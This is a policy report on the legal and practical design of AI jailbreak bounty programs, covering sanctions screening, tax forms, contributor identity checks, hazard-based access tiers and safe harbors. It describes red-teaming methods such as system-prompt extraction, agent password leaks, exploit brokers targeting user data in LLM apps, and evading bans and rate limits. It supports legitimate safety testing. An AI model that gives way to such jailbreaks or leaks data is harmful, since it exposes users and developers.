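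To get credit for disclosing a violation, the organizer must normally contact OFAC before or when any government agency discovers it. Answering a subpoena does not count. If a bank or payment company blocks or rejects the transfer and reports it as the law requires, the organizer gets no credit for disclosing the same violation, even if it didn't know about that report. The organizer must also follow up with a detailed account, which OFAC generally expects within 180 days.

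Anonymity could make a sanctions case more serious. When OFAC judges what a company knew, it considers whether the company designed its process to avoid knowing, or had legitimate reasons for a process that made knowing difficult. An organizer risks a larger penalty if it collects no names because it expects to find Iranians among its winners. Protecting dissidents is a reasonable explanation for hiding names from reviewers, especially if a separate team or platform does the sanctions checks.

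### Stored IP addresses as a reason to know

ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the closest precedent for a fully anonymous bounty. Customers chose which currencies to swap, confirmed that they owned the money and gave the address of a wallet, the digital account to which ShapeShift sent the new currency. For some time, ShapeShift did not check its users against sanctions lists.

OFAC (2025) found that between December 2016 and October 2018 ShapeShift made 17,183 exchanges, worth about $12.6 million, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. ShapeShift had IP addresses for at least some of these users and conceded that it collected no other indication of location. OFAC decided that the addresses gave the company "reason to know" where the users were, and counted this in favor of a stronger penalty. ShapeShift started a sanctions compliance program only after it received a subpoena.

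Because ShapeShift had not disclosed the violations, OFAC based the penalty on its schedule. The schedule rounds each transaction up, so the base penalty came to $39,515,000, more than three times the value of the exchanges. If ShapeShift had disclosed the violations, the base penalty would have been half that value, about $6.3 million. OFAC settled for $750,000, mainly because the company had closed and had little money left. An organizer still in business probably wouldn't get the same reduction.

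ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland, but OFAC could treat it as American because its headquarters and operations were in Denver. Likewise, an organizer that registers a foundation abroad but runs its bounty from San Francisco must still comply with US sanctions.

The organizer of an anonymous bounty typically has a similar record. If the server logs show that Saltmarsh submitted every attempt from Tehran, the organizer has reason to know that Saltmarsh is probably in Iran, even though it never asked for a name. Turning off the logs would not solve the problem, because a payment to someone in Iran would still be a violation, and OFAC might ask why the organizer had turned them off.

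IP addresses are far from perfect evidence. Saltmarsh could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. An Iranian address might belong to a Canadian visiting relatives. An organizer who sees an Iranian address should stop the payment and ask questions, but shouldn't treat a Canadian address as proof that the payment is legal.

After the subpoena, ShapeShift began checking wallets against OFAC's list. An organizer that pays in cryptocurrency can run the same check without learning the recipient's name, but a person under sanctions can open a new wallet in minutes. Wallet and location checks reduce the sanctions risk of paying an unidentified person, but not to near zero. Checking a verified name against the list works better, though false documents remain a problem.

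### Whether a bounty report counts as informational material

US sanctions law exempts trade in "information or informational materials", such as books and films. If the exemption covered jailbreak prompts or written reports, an organizer could pay Saltmarsh in Tehran for one without a license.

There is a plausible argument that the exemption for informational materials covers jailbreak reports. The definition in the Iran sanctions rules, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials*, includes publications and news feeds and is not limited to the examples it gives. According to the eCFR, imports of these materials from Iran are exempt whether or not they are commercial and regardless of format. A jailbreak report is written, and some reports resemble short technical articles. If Saltmarsh had already published an article about a jailbreak and the organizer bought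 a copy, the exemption would probably apply.

A bounty is harder to fit into the exemption because the organizer usually asks for something that does not exist yet, and OFAC's rules exclude materials that are not fully created and in existence on the date of the transaction. The organizer could argue that the transaction happens only when it accepts a finished report. That argument is much stronger if Saltmarsh found the jailbreak before the bounty opened than if Saltmarsh spent a month testing the model because of the offer, since in the second case the organizer seems to be paying for work.

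Whether a payment is allowed also depends on the kind of work. OFAC has a separate license for publishing activities involving Iran, but it doesn't authorize services for developing, producing or designing software. Looking for faults in a chatbot so that its developer can fix them is close to such a service.

A prompt may also be too functional to count as "information or informational materials." A separate Justice Department program, on transfers of sensitive data abroad, uses the same phrase. Its definition, in eCFR's *Information or informational materials*, covers only expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. The definition does not control OFAC's sanctions, but it suggests how the government might argue. A string of odd characters that switches off a safeguard is less like a book than a report explaining why the safeguard failed would be.

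Helping Saltmarsh improve the report could create further legal risk. The private commentary *OFAC Examples of Transactions Exempt as Incident to Underlying Informational Materials Transactions* treats certain peer review and copy editing as exempt. Correcting the grammar therefore seems safe, but asking Saltmarsh to adapt the jailbreak to another model looks like commissioning new work. Giving Saltmarsh access to the model may also be a separate export of a service to Iran, which the exemption for the report would not cover.

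The Cuba rules are less strict. eCFR's *Transactions related to information and informational materials* authorizes creating informational materials, including by employing and paying Cuban nationals. An organizer could therefore pay a Cuban contributor for new writing, but would still have to show that a jailbreak report is informational material and not a software testing service.

OFAC does not appear to have said publicly whether the exemption covers bug bounties. The arguments that it does not are strong enough that an organizer should get a license or written guidance from OFAC before relying on the exemption to pay a reward.

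### The 2022 freeze on Russian and Belarusian rewards

Organizers can also be too cautious. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, HackerOne stopped paying contributors in Russia and Belarus. It said in some emails that it had also paused payments to people "based in Ukraine", The Stack reported, although the United States had not embargoed all of Ukraine.

Several Ukrainian researchers said they couldn't access money they had already earned through HackerOne. One of them, Vladimir Metnëw, shared emails that gave "economic sanctions" in his region as the reason, according to The Daily Swig's *HackerOne lifts 'sanctions' against Ukrainian hackers*. HackerOne restored access, apologized for its communication and attributed the problem to delays in its payment systems. It also withdrew its chief executive's statement that the company would donate the frozen rewards to charity.

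HackerOne said that sanctions might still affect a small number of Ukrainians living in occupied areas. It also apologized for sending a badly worded message about extra background checks to 15 Ukrainians in its most heavily vetted group, who had already given it more information about themselves than most contributors.

The legal basis for stopping payments to everyone in Russia and Belarus was unclear. Neither country was under a general US embargo, and The Stack reported that none of the platforms it asked had identified the sanctions provision that prevented payment. Intigriti, a Belgian platform that also stopped paying, said it couldn't be sure the money would arrive because the bank messaging network SWIFT and the payment company PayPal had suspended services in the region.

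Organizers should tell contributors whether the law forbids a payment or a bank has stopped it. Saltmarsh may need a license from OFAC if the law forbids the payment, but may only need a different bank if a bank has stopped transfers. The law may not have required a policy of refusing to pay, and critics told The Stack that such refusals could encourage researchers to publish flaws or sell them to criminals.

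HackerOne continued to accept reports from people in the affected areas. This was a sensible compromise for ordinary residents of Russia, because developers could still fix the faults they reported. Accepting reports carries more legal risk if the contributor is a blocked person, since Americans may not receive services from one, even for free. It is also riskier if the contributor lives in Iran, because Americans generally may not import services from there. An unsolicited, already written report is the easiest kind to defend as informational material, so an organizer has a better argument for reading it than for paying for it. The organizer should get legal advice before asking a sanctioned sender for more work.

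### Country lists in bounty terms

Many organizers list excluded countries in their terms, but these lists go out of date. Older bounty terms often name Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. An organizer who still uses that list excludes Sudan and Syria, which are no longer under a broad US embargo, and may overlook the occupied parts of Ukraine.

| Place | US position in 2026 | What the bounty's terms should do |
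|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Broad embargo | Exclude residents unless OFAC permits payment |
| Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics | Embargo on these regions | Name the regions, not Ukraine |
| Syria | Broad sanctions lifted in 2025 | Remove from the list; continue to screen names |
| Sudan | Broad sanctions lifted in October 2017 | Remove from the list; continue to screen names |
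| Russia, Belarus | Extensive sanctions on particular people, banks and activities, but no general embargo | Screen names and banks; explain any wider exclusion |

OFAC allowed most transactions with Syria from May 23, 2025, and President Trump revoked the underlying sanctions orders effective July 1. Some people in Syria and Sudan are still blocked individually, so an organizer needs to screen the names of contributors there, as it would anywhere else.

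The terms should usually exclude people based on where they live, not their citizenship. The embargo on Iran generally doesn't cover an Iranian citizen who has settled in Berlin. The Cuba rules are stricter and can cover Cuban nationals outside Cuba, although those who have settled permanently elsewhere can usually receive payment.

An organizer may exclude more places than the law requires, for example because a developer does not offer its model there, but it should not describe that choice as a sanctions requirement. US law no longer generally forbids paying a researcher in Damascus, and one who reads that it does might sell a jailbreak elsewhere. The organizer should date its list of excluded places, link to OFAC's current programs and check the list before each new round.

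### Checking who is paying

Contributors can also break sanctions law by taking money from an organizer under sanctions. On February 24, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian company that bought exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of software flaws). Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the network had bought at least eight stolen exploits from a former employee of a US defense contractor. The employee, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

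Operation Zero had advertised its purchases much as legitimate bounty programs do. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026) described millions of dollars in bounties for researchers who found ways into widely used software, including American operating systems and encrypted messaging apps. The company did not tell the software's developers about the flaws, and it said it would sell only to customers outside NATO countries.

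The Treasury said Operation Zero had also tried to develop ways to extract personal and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications such as large language models. A contributor who had found a way to make a chatbot reveal other users' files might therefore have received an offer from the company. The Treasury also imposed sanctions on a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operated in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan and offered bounties for flaws in American software.

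Americans may not provide services to these companies or receive money from them. Strict liability also applies to individual contributors, so if Saltmarsh is American and takes $10,000 from Operation Zero without recognizing the name, OFAC could impose a penalty. A contributor who isn't American may face sanctions for materially supporting the company. The Treasury used that ground against two people who had worked with Operation Zero.

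Before accepting an offer, Saltmarsh should find out the payer's legal name and look it up in OFAC's free search tool. A clear result helps but doesn't rule out a sanctioned payer, because a listed broker could use a new company or an intermediary. Saltmarsh should also ask who will receive the jailbreak and whether the affected developer will learn of it. Legitimate organizers sometimes delay telling a developer, but if an organizer refuses to name itself, pays only in cryptocurrency and won't say who gets the jailbreak, Saltmarsh can't assess the legal risk of accepting.

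## Checking who the contributors are

Sanctions law gives an American organizer a strong reason to learn Saltmarsh's legal name before paying, but the organizer still has to decide when to ask and what proof to accept. Asking everyone for a passport at the start may drive away good contributors, but an organizer that waits until payment may already have accepted a report from someone it can't pay.

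### Who has a legal duty to check

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require some businesses to verify who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering. In the United States they apply to banks, brokers and money transmitters (businesses that send money from one person to another). When an individual opens a bank account, the bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify the person's identity. An organizer that pays a bounty from its own funds is buying something for itself, so these rules generally don't apply to it. UK and EU money-laundering rules also cover only certain types of business.

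A platform has more reason to worry because it passes money from organizers to contributors. US rules exempt some payment processors and some companies that move money only as part of another service, but a platform needs legal advice on whether it qualifies. It can also have a payment company handle the transfers and the identity checks that come with them. Huntr uses Stripe for this under its *Participation Guidelines*.

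0DIN attributes its identity requirement to "both policy and law" but doesn't name the law. An ordinary organizer needs names to comply with sanctions and tax reporting rules and to meet the requirements of its bank or payment company. An organizer that wants identity documents for another reason, such as deterring misuse, should present this as its own policy.

### Tax forms and a $25,000 reward

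US payers must report prizes and payments for services once they total at least $2,000 to one person in a year. According to the Federal Register, Congress raised the threshold from $600 for payments made after December 31, 2025. Payers use one form for prizes awarded for services and another for other prizes, according to the Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* (2026). A bounty could be either kind, but the threshold is the same.

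An American contributor normally gives the organizer a taxpayer number on Form W-9. If Saltmarsh refuses, the organizer must withhold 24 percent of the reward and send it to the government. Saltmarsh would then receive $19,000 of a $25,000 reward. For Saltmarsh to receive the full $25,000, the organizer would have to raise the reward to about $32,895. Saltmarsh can't delay the withholding by saying that a number is on the way. The IRS's *General Instructions for Certain Information Returns* (2026) allow a 60-day wait for interest, dividends and some investment payments, but not for independent work.

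A contributor who isn't American gives the organizer a W-8 form instead. The United States generally doesn't tax foreigners on pay for work done abroad, but payers must usually withhold 30 percent of pay for work done inside the country unless a treaty reduces the rate.

| Saltmarsh's situation | Withheld from $25,000 | Saltmarsh receives |
|---|---|---|
| American, gives a W-9 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Gives no form, so the organizer presumes that Saltmarsh is American | $6,000 | $19,000 |
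| Foreign, gives a W-8, worked abroad | $0 | $25,000 |
| Foreign, gives a W-8, worked in the United States with no treaty relief | $7,500 | $17,500 |

These amounts apply if the bounty is pay for work. If it is instead a prize from an American company, it can count as US income even if the winner never left Brazil, so an organizer should get tax advice before promising a foreign contributor the full amount.

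An organizer can't keep the payment anonymous just by withholding $6,000. It must file a form for anyone it withheld tax from, even if the payment was below $2,000, and the form has spaces for the recipient's name and address. Saltmarsh would also have to come forward to claim credit for the $6,000 on a tax return.

An organizer that pays Saltmarsh $1,500 once in a year is below the threshold and has nothing to report, although sanctions law still applies. If it pays Saltmarsh $1,500 twice that year, the total is $3,000 and it must report both payments. An organizer that knows only handles can't tell whether two payments of $1,500 went to the same person.

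The tax rules also have a gap for payments made through certain payment networks. The payer doesn't file these forms for such payments, and the network has to report a payee only if that person received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions during the year. A single $25,000 bounty could therefore go unreported, although Saltmarsh would still owe any tax due on it. Not every company that sends money counts as such a network, so an organizer should ask its payment company who will file the form.

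### Paying in cryptocurrency

The IRS treats cryptocurrency as property and applies the same reporting and withholding rules to its dollar value on the day of payment. If Saltmarsh wins $25,000 in Bitcoin and gives no taxpayer number, the organizer should send Bitcoin worth $19,000 and pay the government $6,000.

When an organizer pays Saltmarsh by ordinary bank transfer, Saltmarsh's bank has already verified its customer, and both banks have their own sanctions duties. The organizer can also send Bitcoin directly from its own wallet to Saltmarsh's, without involving a regulated company. Under US Treasury guidance, someone who spends cryptocurrency on goods or services isn't a money transmitter, so the organizer still has no KYC duty. But if the organizer doesn't screen Saltmarsh, probably nobody will before the money moves.

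Saltmarsh will probably have to show identification to an exchange when converting the Bitcoin to dollars. The exchange won't tell the organizer what it learned, and by then the organizer will already have paid. In the European Union, cryptocurrency companies must collect information about the sender and recipient of every transfer, however small, so an organizer that pays through an EU exchange will probably have to provide Saltmarsh's name.

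### When to check

An organizer can check identity before it gives people access to the test, before they submit a finding or before it pays them.

| Time of the check | Examples | People checked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | OpenAI's biology bounty | Everyone the organizer admits | Collects personal data from many people who will never find anything |
| Before submission | HackerOne, Bugcrowd | Everyone who reports a finding | Misses people who find something and keep it |
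| Before payment | 0DIN, Huntr | People about to receive money | The organizer may already have a report from someone it can't pay |

Checking identities before access can involve far more people than checking them before payment. Anthropic's 2025 public test had 339 reported participants and four winning teams. Checking before access would have meant collecting at least 339 identity documents, while checking before payment would have required documents only from the winners. Checking everyone may be justified for questions about chemical weapons, because people can learn something dangerous without winning, but it would be excessive for a contest to extract a secret phrase.

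In 2026 two large platforms began checking contributors' identities earlier. HackerOne started requiring verified identity for submissions to paid programs between July and September, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), a post by its vice president of operations. The platform was receiving large numbers of AI-assisted reports, and submissions in those three months were 130 percent higher than a year earlier. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* reported that HackerOne also wanted to process valid reports faster and keep researchers' reputations tied to verified identities. The outlet first attributed the change to payment regulations, but corrected this after HackerOne explained that it already verified people before paying them.

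Lee wrote that the proportion of useful reports was improving. However, HackerOne also added staff and began closing some reports automatically during the same period, so it's hard to tell how much the identity check helped. October's report count was only slightly below September's record.

Bugcrowd, a competing platform, introduced a similar rule in May. It had found people using several accounts to avoid bans and submit large numbers of poor reports, and had seen attempts to use its feedback to train AI systems. This matters for a jailbreak bounty because someone with 20 accounts could get 20 times as much feedback from an automated grader as the rules allow. Limiting each verified person to one account makes this much harder.

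Both platforms still accept reports without identification through vulnerability disclosure programs, which are standing channels for reporting faults and usually don't pay.

### How HackerOne's check works

HackerOne uses Veriff, an identity-verification company, to check contributors' documents. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, a contributor must be at least 18 and photograph an original, unexpired document, such as a passport or driver's license. Veriff may also ask for a photo of the contributor holding it. The name must match the one on the contributor's tax form, and each person can verify only one profile.

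Contributors must not use a VPN or other tool that hides their connection during the check. They must have their document ready because the session closes after about five minutes. HackerOne usually emails the result within 72 hours but may later reverse an approval if a manual review finds a problem. People under 18 can ask HackerOne's support team about other ways to verify their identity.

HackerOne's verification lasts 12 months. HackerOne reminds contributors a month before it expires, and those who don't renew can no longer submit to paid programs and lose their places in programs that require verification. Bugcrowd intends to check contributors only once. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* asks for a live selfie and a government document, and lets people who have already verified themselves for payments or background checks skip the process. Yearly renewal gives HackerOne a better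 chance of noticing that someone has sold an account, but contributors have to show their documents more often.

An organizer can't waive or speed up HackerOne's check, or see a contributor's verification status in HackerOne's system. But verified contributors have a green badge on their profiles, and the organizer can infer that anyone who submits to its paid program has passed. It doesn't learn the person's name, address or document number from the check. If Saltmarsh uses HackerOne's email alias, the organizer doesn't see a personal email address either.

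### What the checks can establish

Checking an identity document against a selfie gives good evidence that the person in front of the camera matches the document. It gives weaker evidence of where that person lives, and it can't show who will use the account later.

Interactive Brokers, an online stockbroker in Connecticut, had to follow KYC rules and still served people in embargoed places. OFAC (2025) found that more than 200 account holders in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea had made nearly 12,000 transactions over five years. The vast majority had provided KYC information indicating that they lived elsewhere. Their apparent locations came from IP addresses, sometimes combined with further research on the customer. OFAC didn't say how many had lied and how many had moved or were traveling.

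The company tried to block connections from embargoed places, but a software bug let some customers through, and the list of blocked addresses omitted Crimea until 2019 and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until 2021. An employee also dismissed a correct match with the sanctions list as a false alarm. In another case, the company sent about $339,000 for a blocked person while an alert about that person was waiting for review. It paid $11.8 million to settle these and other violations.

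A bounty organizer should therefore compare the country on a contributor's document with where the person connects from, and make a named employee responsible for resolving any conflict before payment. Many security researchers use VPNs for good reasons, so a hidden location shouldn't disqualify anyone. The organizer can ask Saltmarsh to turn off the VPN for a short check before paying.

North Korean IT workers have got past stricter checks by using other people's identities. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, and Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her Arizona home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. A year earlier, the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a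 North Korean after four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real person.

Bounty organizers rarely interview anyone, so a false identity may be even easier to use. A live selfie would stop someone who has only a stolen document, but it may not stop someone who pays the document's owner to take the selfie. HackerOne permanently bans people who let someone else verify for them, but it has to detect them first. An organizer should look for signs such as a bank account in a different name, or several contributors who share a device or payment account.

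OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their experience and affiliation, and it can confirm a university post by writing to the university. These details help it choose people who can judge whether a model's answer is accurate, but the same expertise makes misuse easier.

Past conduct is more informative about how someone treats rules. To join HackerOne Clear, the platform's most heavily vetted group, a contributor needs at least $15,000 in lifetime bounty earnings and minimum scores for the quality and impact of earlier reports. At $1,000 per finding, $15,000 is 15 paid reports. Veriff also considers past conduct in its own invitation-only bounty, hosted by Intigriti, by asking applicants for their platform profile, a summary of their experience and examples of valid findings.

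Clear also requires a criminal background check. This can reveal a conviction for extortion, but it misses undetected crimes and any that the searched databases don't include. It could also exclude a skilled contributor over an old offense unrelated to the work. An organizer using such a check should decide in advance which convictions matter and give people a chance to explain them.

Checking a contributor's identity, background or past work doesn't establish their intent. Someone with a biology degree, a clean record and 50 valid reports could still keep a copy of a jailbreak to sell, so the organizer shouldn't give contributors more dangerous material just because they have passed a check.

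### The costs of asking for documents

Some honest people can't pass a document check. HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Many of them are children, and few are likely to enter an AI bounty, but refugees and other people with unusual documents face a similar problem. Payment companies can exclude others. Huntr can't pay contributors in countries that Stripe doesn't serve, so it offers to donate their rewards to charity.

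Other people have acceptable documents but would be in danger if someone linked their names to their work. For example, a researcher who has shown that a government's favored chatbot leaks users' data may fear that government more than any lawsuit. The danger depends on who could get the records. HackerOne (2026) says in its privacy policy that it may disclose personal data when authorities or courts lawfully require it, and that it makes reasonable efforts to tell the person first unless the law forbids it.

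Stored identity documents and face scans are also a target for thieves, and people can't replace their face as they can a stolen passport. HackerOne generally keeps both for seven years after its relationship with a contributor ends, unless the law requires a different period. Illinois, for example, generally requires companies to destroy face scans within three years of a person's last contact with them.

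In August 2025, attackers accessed some of HackerOne's customer-management data through another company's software. BeyondMachines' *HackerOne reports data breach through third-party Salesforce Drift Integration* listed contact records and account details among the exposed data, but not identity documents. That October, the messaging service Discord said an attack on a customer service contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which many had submitted to prove their age.

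Contributors also can't easily check what happens to their documents. Discord later assured users that outside companies would delete their IDs quickly, usually as soon as they had confirmed the user's age. Fortune (2026) reported that a since-deleted version of Discord's FAQ appeared to contradict this.

An organizer can reduce the damage from a breach by keeping fewer records. After verifying Saltmarsh's passport, it may need to keep the name, the date and the result of the sanctions check, along with the tax form. It usually doesn't need a copy of the passport photo. It should ask its lawyers which records it must keep, tell contributors when it will delete the rest, and prevent the people who review findings from seeing any of these records.

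### A third party that knows the name

An organizer can avoid holding these documents by having a trusted third party do the checks and make the payment. The third party would verify Saltmarsh's identity, age and country, screen the name against sanctions lists and collect the tax form. It would then tell the organizer only that the person behind the handle is eligible.

HackerOne already does something similar for Clear and for some paid security tests. With a contributor's consent, it tells customers that the person has passed checks to a certain standard, but doesn't share the personal data used in those checks.

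US tax rules allow this arrangement. Under IRS instructions, a company that pays on someone else's behalf can be the payer for reporting purposes if it manages or oversees the payment. The platform then files the form, and the organizer doesn't need Saltmarsh's taxpayer number. Sending the money to a friend of Saltmarsh doesn't have the same effect, because anyone who receives reportable income belonging to someone else generally has to file a form naming the real owner.

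Sanctions law is stricter, because the organizer may still have violated sanctions if the third party makes a mistake and the money goes to a blocked person. The organizer should therefore find out exactly what the third party checks, require a new screening immediately before each payment, and have an auditor test the system. The contract should also specify who bears the cost of a mistake.

The organizer may need to know a little more than whether a contributor is eligible. If a test could reveal technology covered by export controls, the organizer needs to know whether that person's participation requires a license, which the third party can determine from their citizenship and immigration status. The organizer also needs a permanent identifier for each person, so that banned people can't return as someone new. This can be a random number, which doesn't reveal the person's name.

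Both sides should agree in advance when the third party will reveal the name. A credible report that Saltmarsh used a finding in an attack would justify that, but a complaint that Saltmarsh publicly criticized the organizer would not. A court could order disclosure in other cases, so the third party shouldn't promise contributors absolute secrecy. Holding documents from many programs also makes the third party a more attractive target for thieves.

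Digital credentials may eventually reduce the need to hand over documents. EU countries are due to offer their residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, which should let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. But a sanctions check compares names, so somebody would still need to know Saltmarsh's name.

### Matching checks to the hazard

An organizer can let people try harmless tasks with only a handle and ask for more identifying information as the possible harm increases.

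| Task | Before access | Before payment | Limits on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target, such as a secret phrase or an invented patient's file | Handle, declared age and country, location check | Verified name, sanctions screening, tax form if needed | Open to the public |
| Method that could help with ordinary crime, such as getting a model to write destructive code | Verified identity, one account per person | New screening, payment account in the same name | Closed test system with harmless code |
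| Questions about biological or chemical weapons | Verified identity, sanctions screening, relevant skill, good record; citizenship where export controls apply | New screening, payment account in the same name | Small group, fixed questions, secrecy agreement, staff review of activity |
| Model with its safeguards removed | In-person or equivalent checks, references, signed contract | Ordinary payment to a known contractor | No public bounty |

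A third party could do the name checks in the first three rows, so that the organizer knows Saltmarsh only by a handle. In the last row, the organizer itself needs to know whom it is trusting with an unguarded model.

The organizer should base its checks on how dangerous the output is, not on the size of the reward, because a $500 jailbreak might reveal something much more harmful than a $10,000 secret phrase. The organizer should screen for sanctions whenever it pays someone, because even a small payment can violate them.

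A program that judges contributors by their past work needs a way for new people to start. Node.js, a widely used open-source software project, set a minimum reputation score for reports through HackerOne after a surge in poor submissions. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that since February 19, researchers without a score have had to contact the project's security team through a chat group instead. GitHub (2026) also set a threshold, but it allows researchers who don't meet it up to four initial submissions. GitHub's approach suits the less dangerous tasks in the table better, because newcomers can build a record but can't flood the reviewers.

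Saltmarsh could begin with invented patient files and submit three valid findings under a handle. The organizer could then offer access to the closed malware test if Saltmarsh verified their identity with the platform. The organizer should publish the conditions for moving up to closed tests, so that contributors can decide early whether they are willing to give their names. Those who are unwilling could stay with the harmless tasks, but would still have to identify themselves to the platform to receive a reward.

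Contributors may get a more dangerous answer than the organizer expected. If Saltmarsh is looking for a secret phrase and the model starts describing a pathogen, the organizer should end the session and have its own staff investigate. It shouldn't ask Saltmarsh to continue until Saltmarsh has passed the checks for that kind of work.

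## Writing terms and safe harbors for people whose intent is unknown

Even after an organizer checks Saltmarsh's passport, Saltmarsh needs to know how the organizer will treat someone who attacks its model. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and doing it without permission could lead to a lost account or a lawsuit. A safe harbor is a promise to protect people who follow stated rules. In a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to take legal action over their testing, and in a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend or penalize their accounts.

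An organizer can't see contributors' intentions, but it can see a good deal of what they do and write its promises around that.

### Unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who go beyond the access they have, as well as those who have none. A company can usually sue under the act only if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in return for money hadn't violated the act, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

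By the same reasoning, Saltmarsh probably doesn't violate the act by typing a forbidden prompt into an ordinary chatbot account. But the Court didn't decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Tricking a chatbot into opening another customer's files is also much closer to conventional hacking than getting it to write something offensive.

Under a May 2022 charging policy in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, federal prosecutors will not charge someone merely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. One of the department's examples is using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits them, so Saltmarsh's handle alone shouldn't lead to a federal hacking charge. If the company expressly revokes access, for example in a cease and desist letter that Saltmarsh receives and understands, prosecutors may treat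 any later use as unauthorized.

The policy also protects good-faith security research, but not extortion. It defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to improve security or safety.

It is unclear how much AI testing this definition covers. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent leak passwords is plainly a security flaw, but one that produces a racist joke may not be. HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Defendants also can't enforce the policy in court, and it has no effect on civil lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide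 Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. A contributor therefore also needs a promise from the company.

Permission matters even more in the UK, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and, as originally passed, contains no defense for research.

### Getting around technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Some of the software around an AI model is probably copyrighted, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as circumvention. Copyright owners can sue, and a willful violation for private financial gain can be a crime, which would particularly concern someone seeking a reward.

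The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers requested one for tests of AI "trustworthiness", which included bias and harmful outputs. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused. However, the Office's reasons were mostly favorable to people who write jailbreaks.

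The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that jailbreak prompts were unlikely to violate section 1201, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts can pass a filter and the Office saw no evidence that the system processes a jailbreak differently from other prompts. It took a similar view of researchers who open new accounts after a ban, since they still log in with valid details. It also doubted that researchers break this law by spacing out their requests or changing internet addresses to avoid a limit on the number of requests. Breaking into the login system, however, could be a violation.

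The researchers hadn't given an example of a study that anyone abandoned because of section 1201. One person banned by the image generator Midjourney opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Copyright Office blamed the researchers' difficulties on companies' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. It also feared that an exemption could imply that similar testing outside the exemption's terms was illegal.

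The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, partly disagreed. It thought a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer, would be circumventing a technical measure. A court could agree. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reading but warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

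The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit their first comments. For now, an organizer should waive any section 1201 claim it might have, because it gives up little by doing so and contributors then don't have to rely on an untested interpretation.

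Saltmarsh also shouldn't treat the ruling as permission to return after a ban. Opening a new account probably doesn't violate copyright law, but it could be unauthorized access under the hacking law if the company has clearly told Saltmarsh to stay away.

### Usage policies and suspended accounts

A company can sue someone for breaking its terms of service, but it is much more likely to close the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They wrote that lost subscriptions could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, although the U.S. Copyright Office noted that they gave no evidence for this figure. Losing an account does more harm to someone who also uses it for a job.

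A company that offers a legal safe harbor can keep its promise not to sue Saltmarsh while its automated filters lock Saltmarsh out halfway through a contest. An organizer should therefore waive the parts of the usage policy that conflict with the test and set up a way to restore accounts. OpenAI widened its legal safe harbor to include some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection.

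### Three ways to decide whom to protect

The first option is to protect anyone who follows the rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow their disclosure policies, whoever they are. If there is a dispute, someone other than the company judges the researcher's conduct afterwards. The company gives up only lawsuits against people who behaved well, and it can still sue a contributor who breaks the rules by attacking a clinic, for example. This is a persuasive argument for extending the promise to people who use pseudonyms.

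The argument is weaker for protecting accounts from suspension. A company that leaves a suspicious account open may give an attacker more time, and suing later doesn't help much if the attacker has already copied dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues recognized that companies would have trouble telling researchers from attackers. They sketched a system in which researchers register their projects in advance, giving names, proof of affiliation and the sensitive topics they plan to test. The company could suspend an unregistered account, and it would consider whether a registered one belonged to a recognized institution. Saltmarsh, a hobbyist who uses a handle, would get the legal protection they proposed but probably not the technical protection against suspension.

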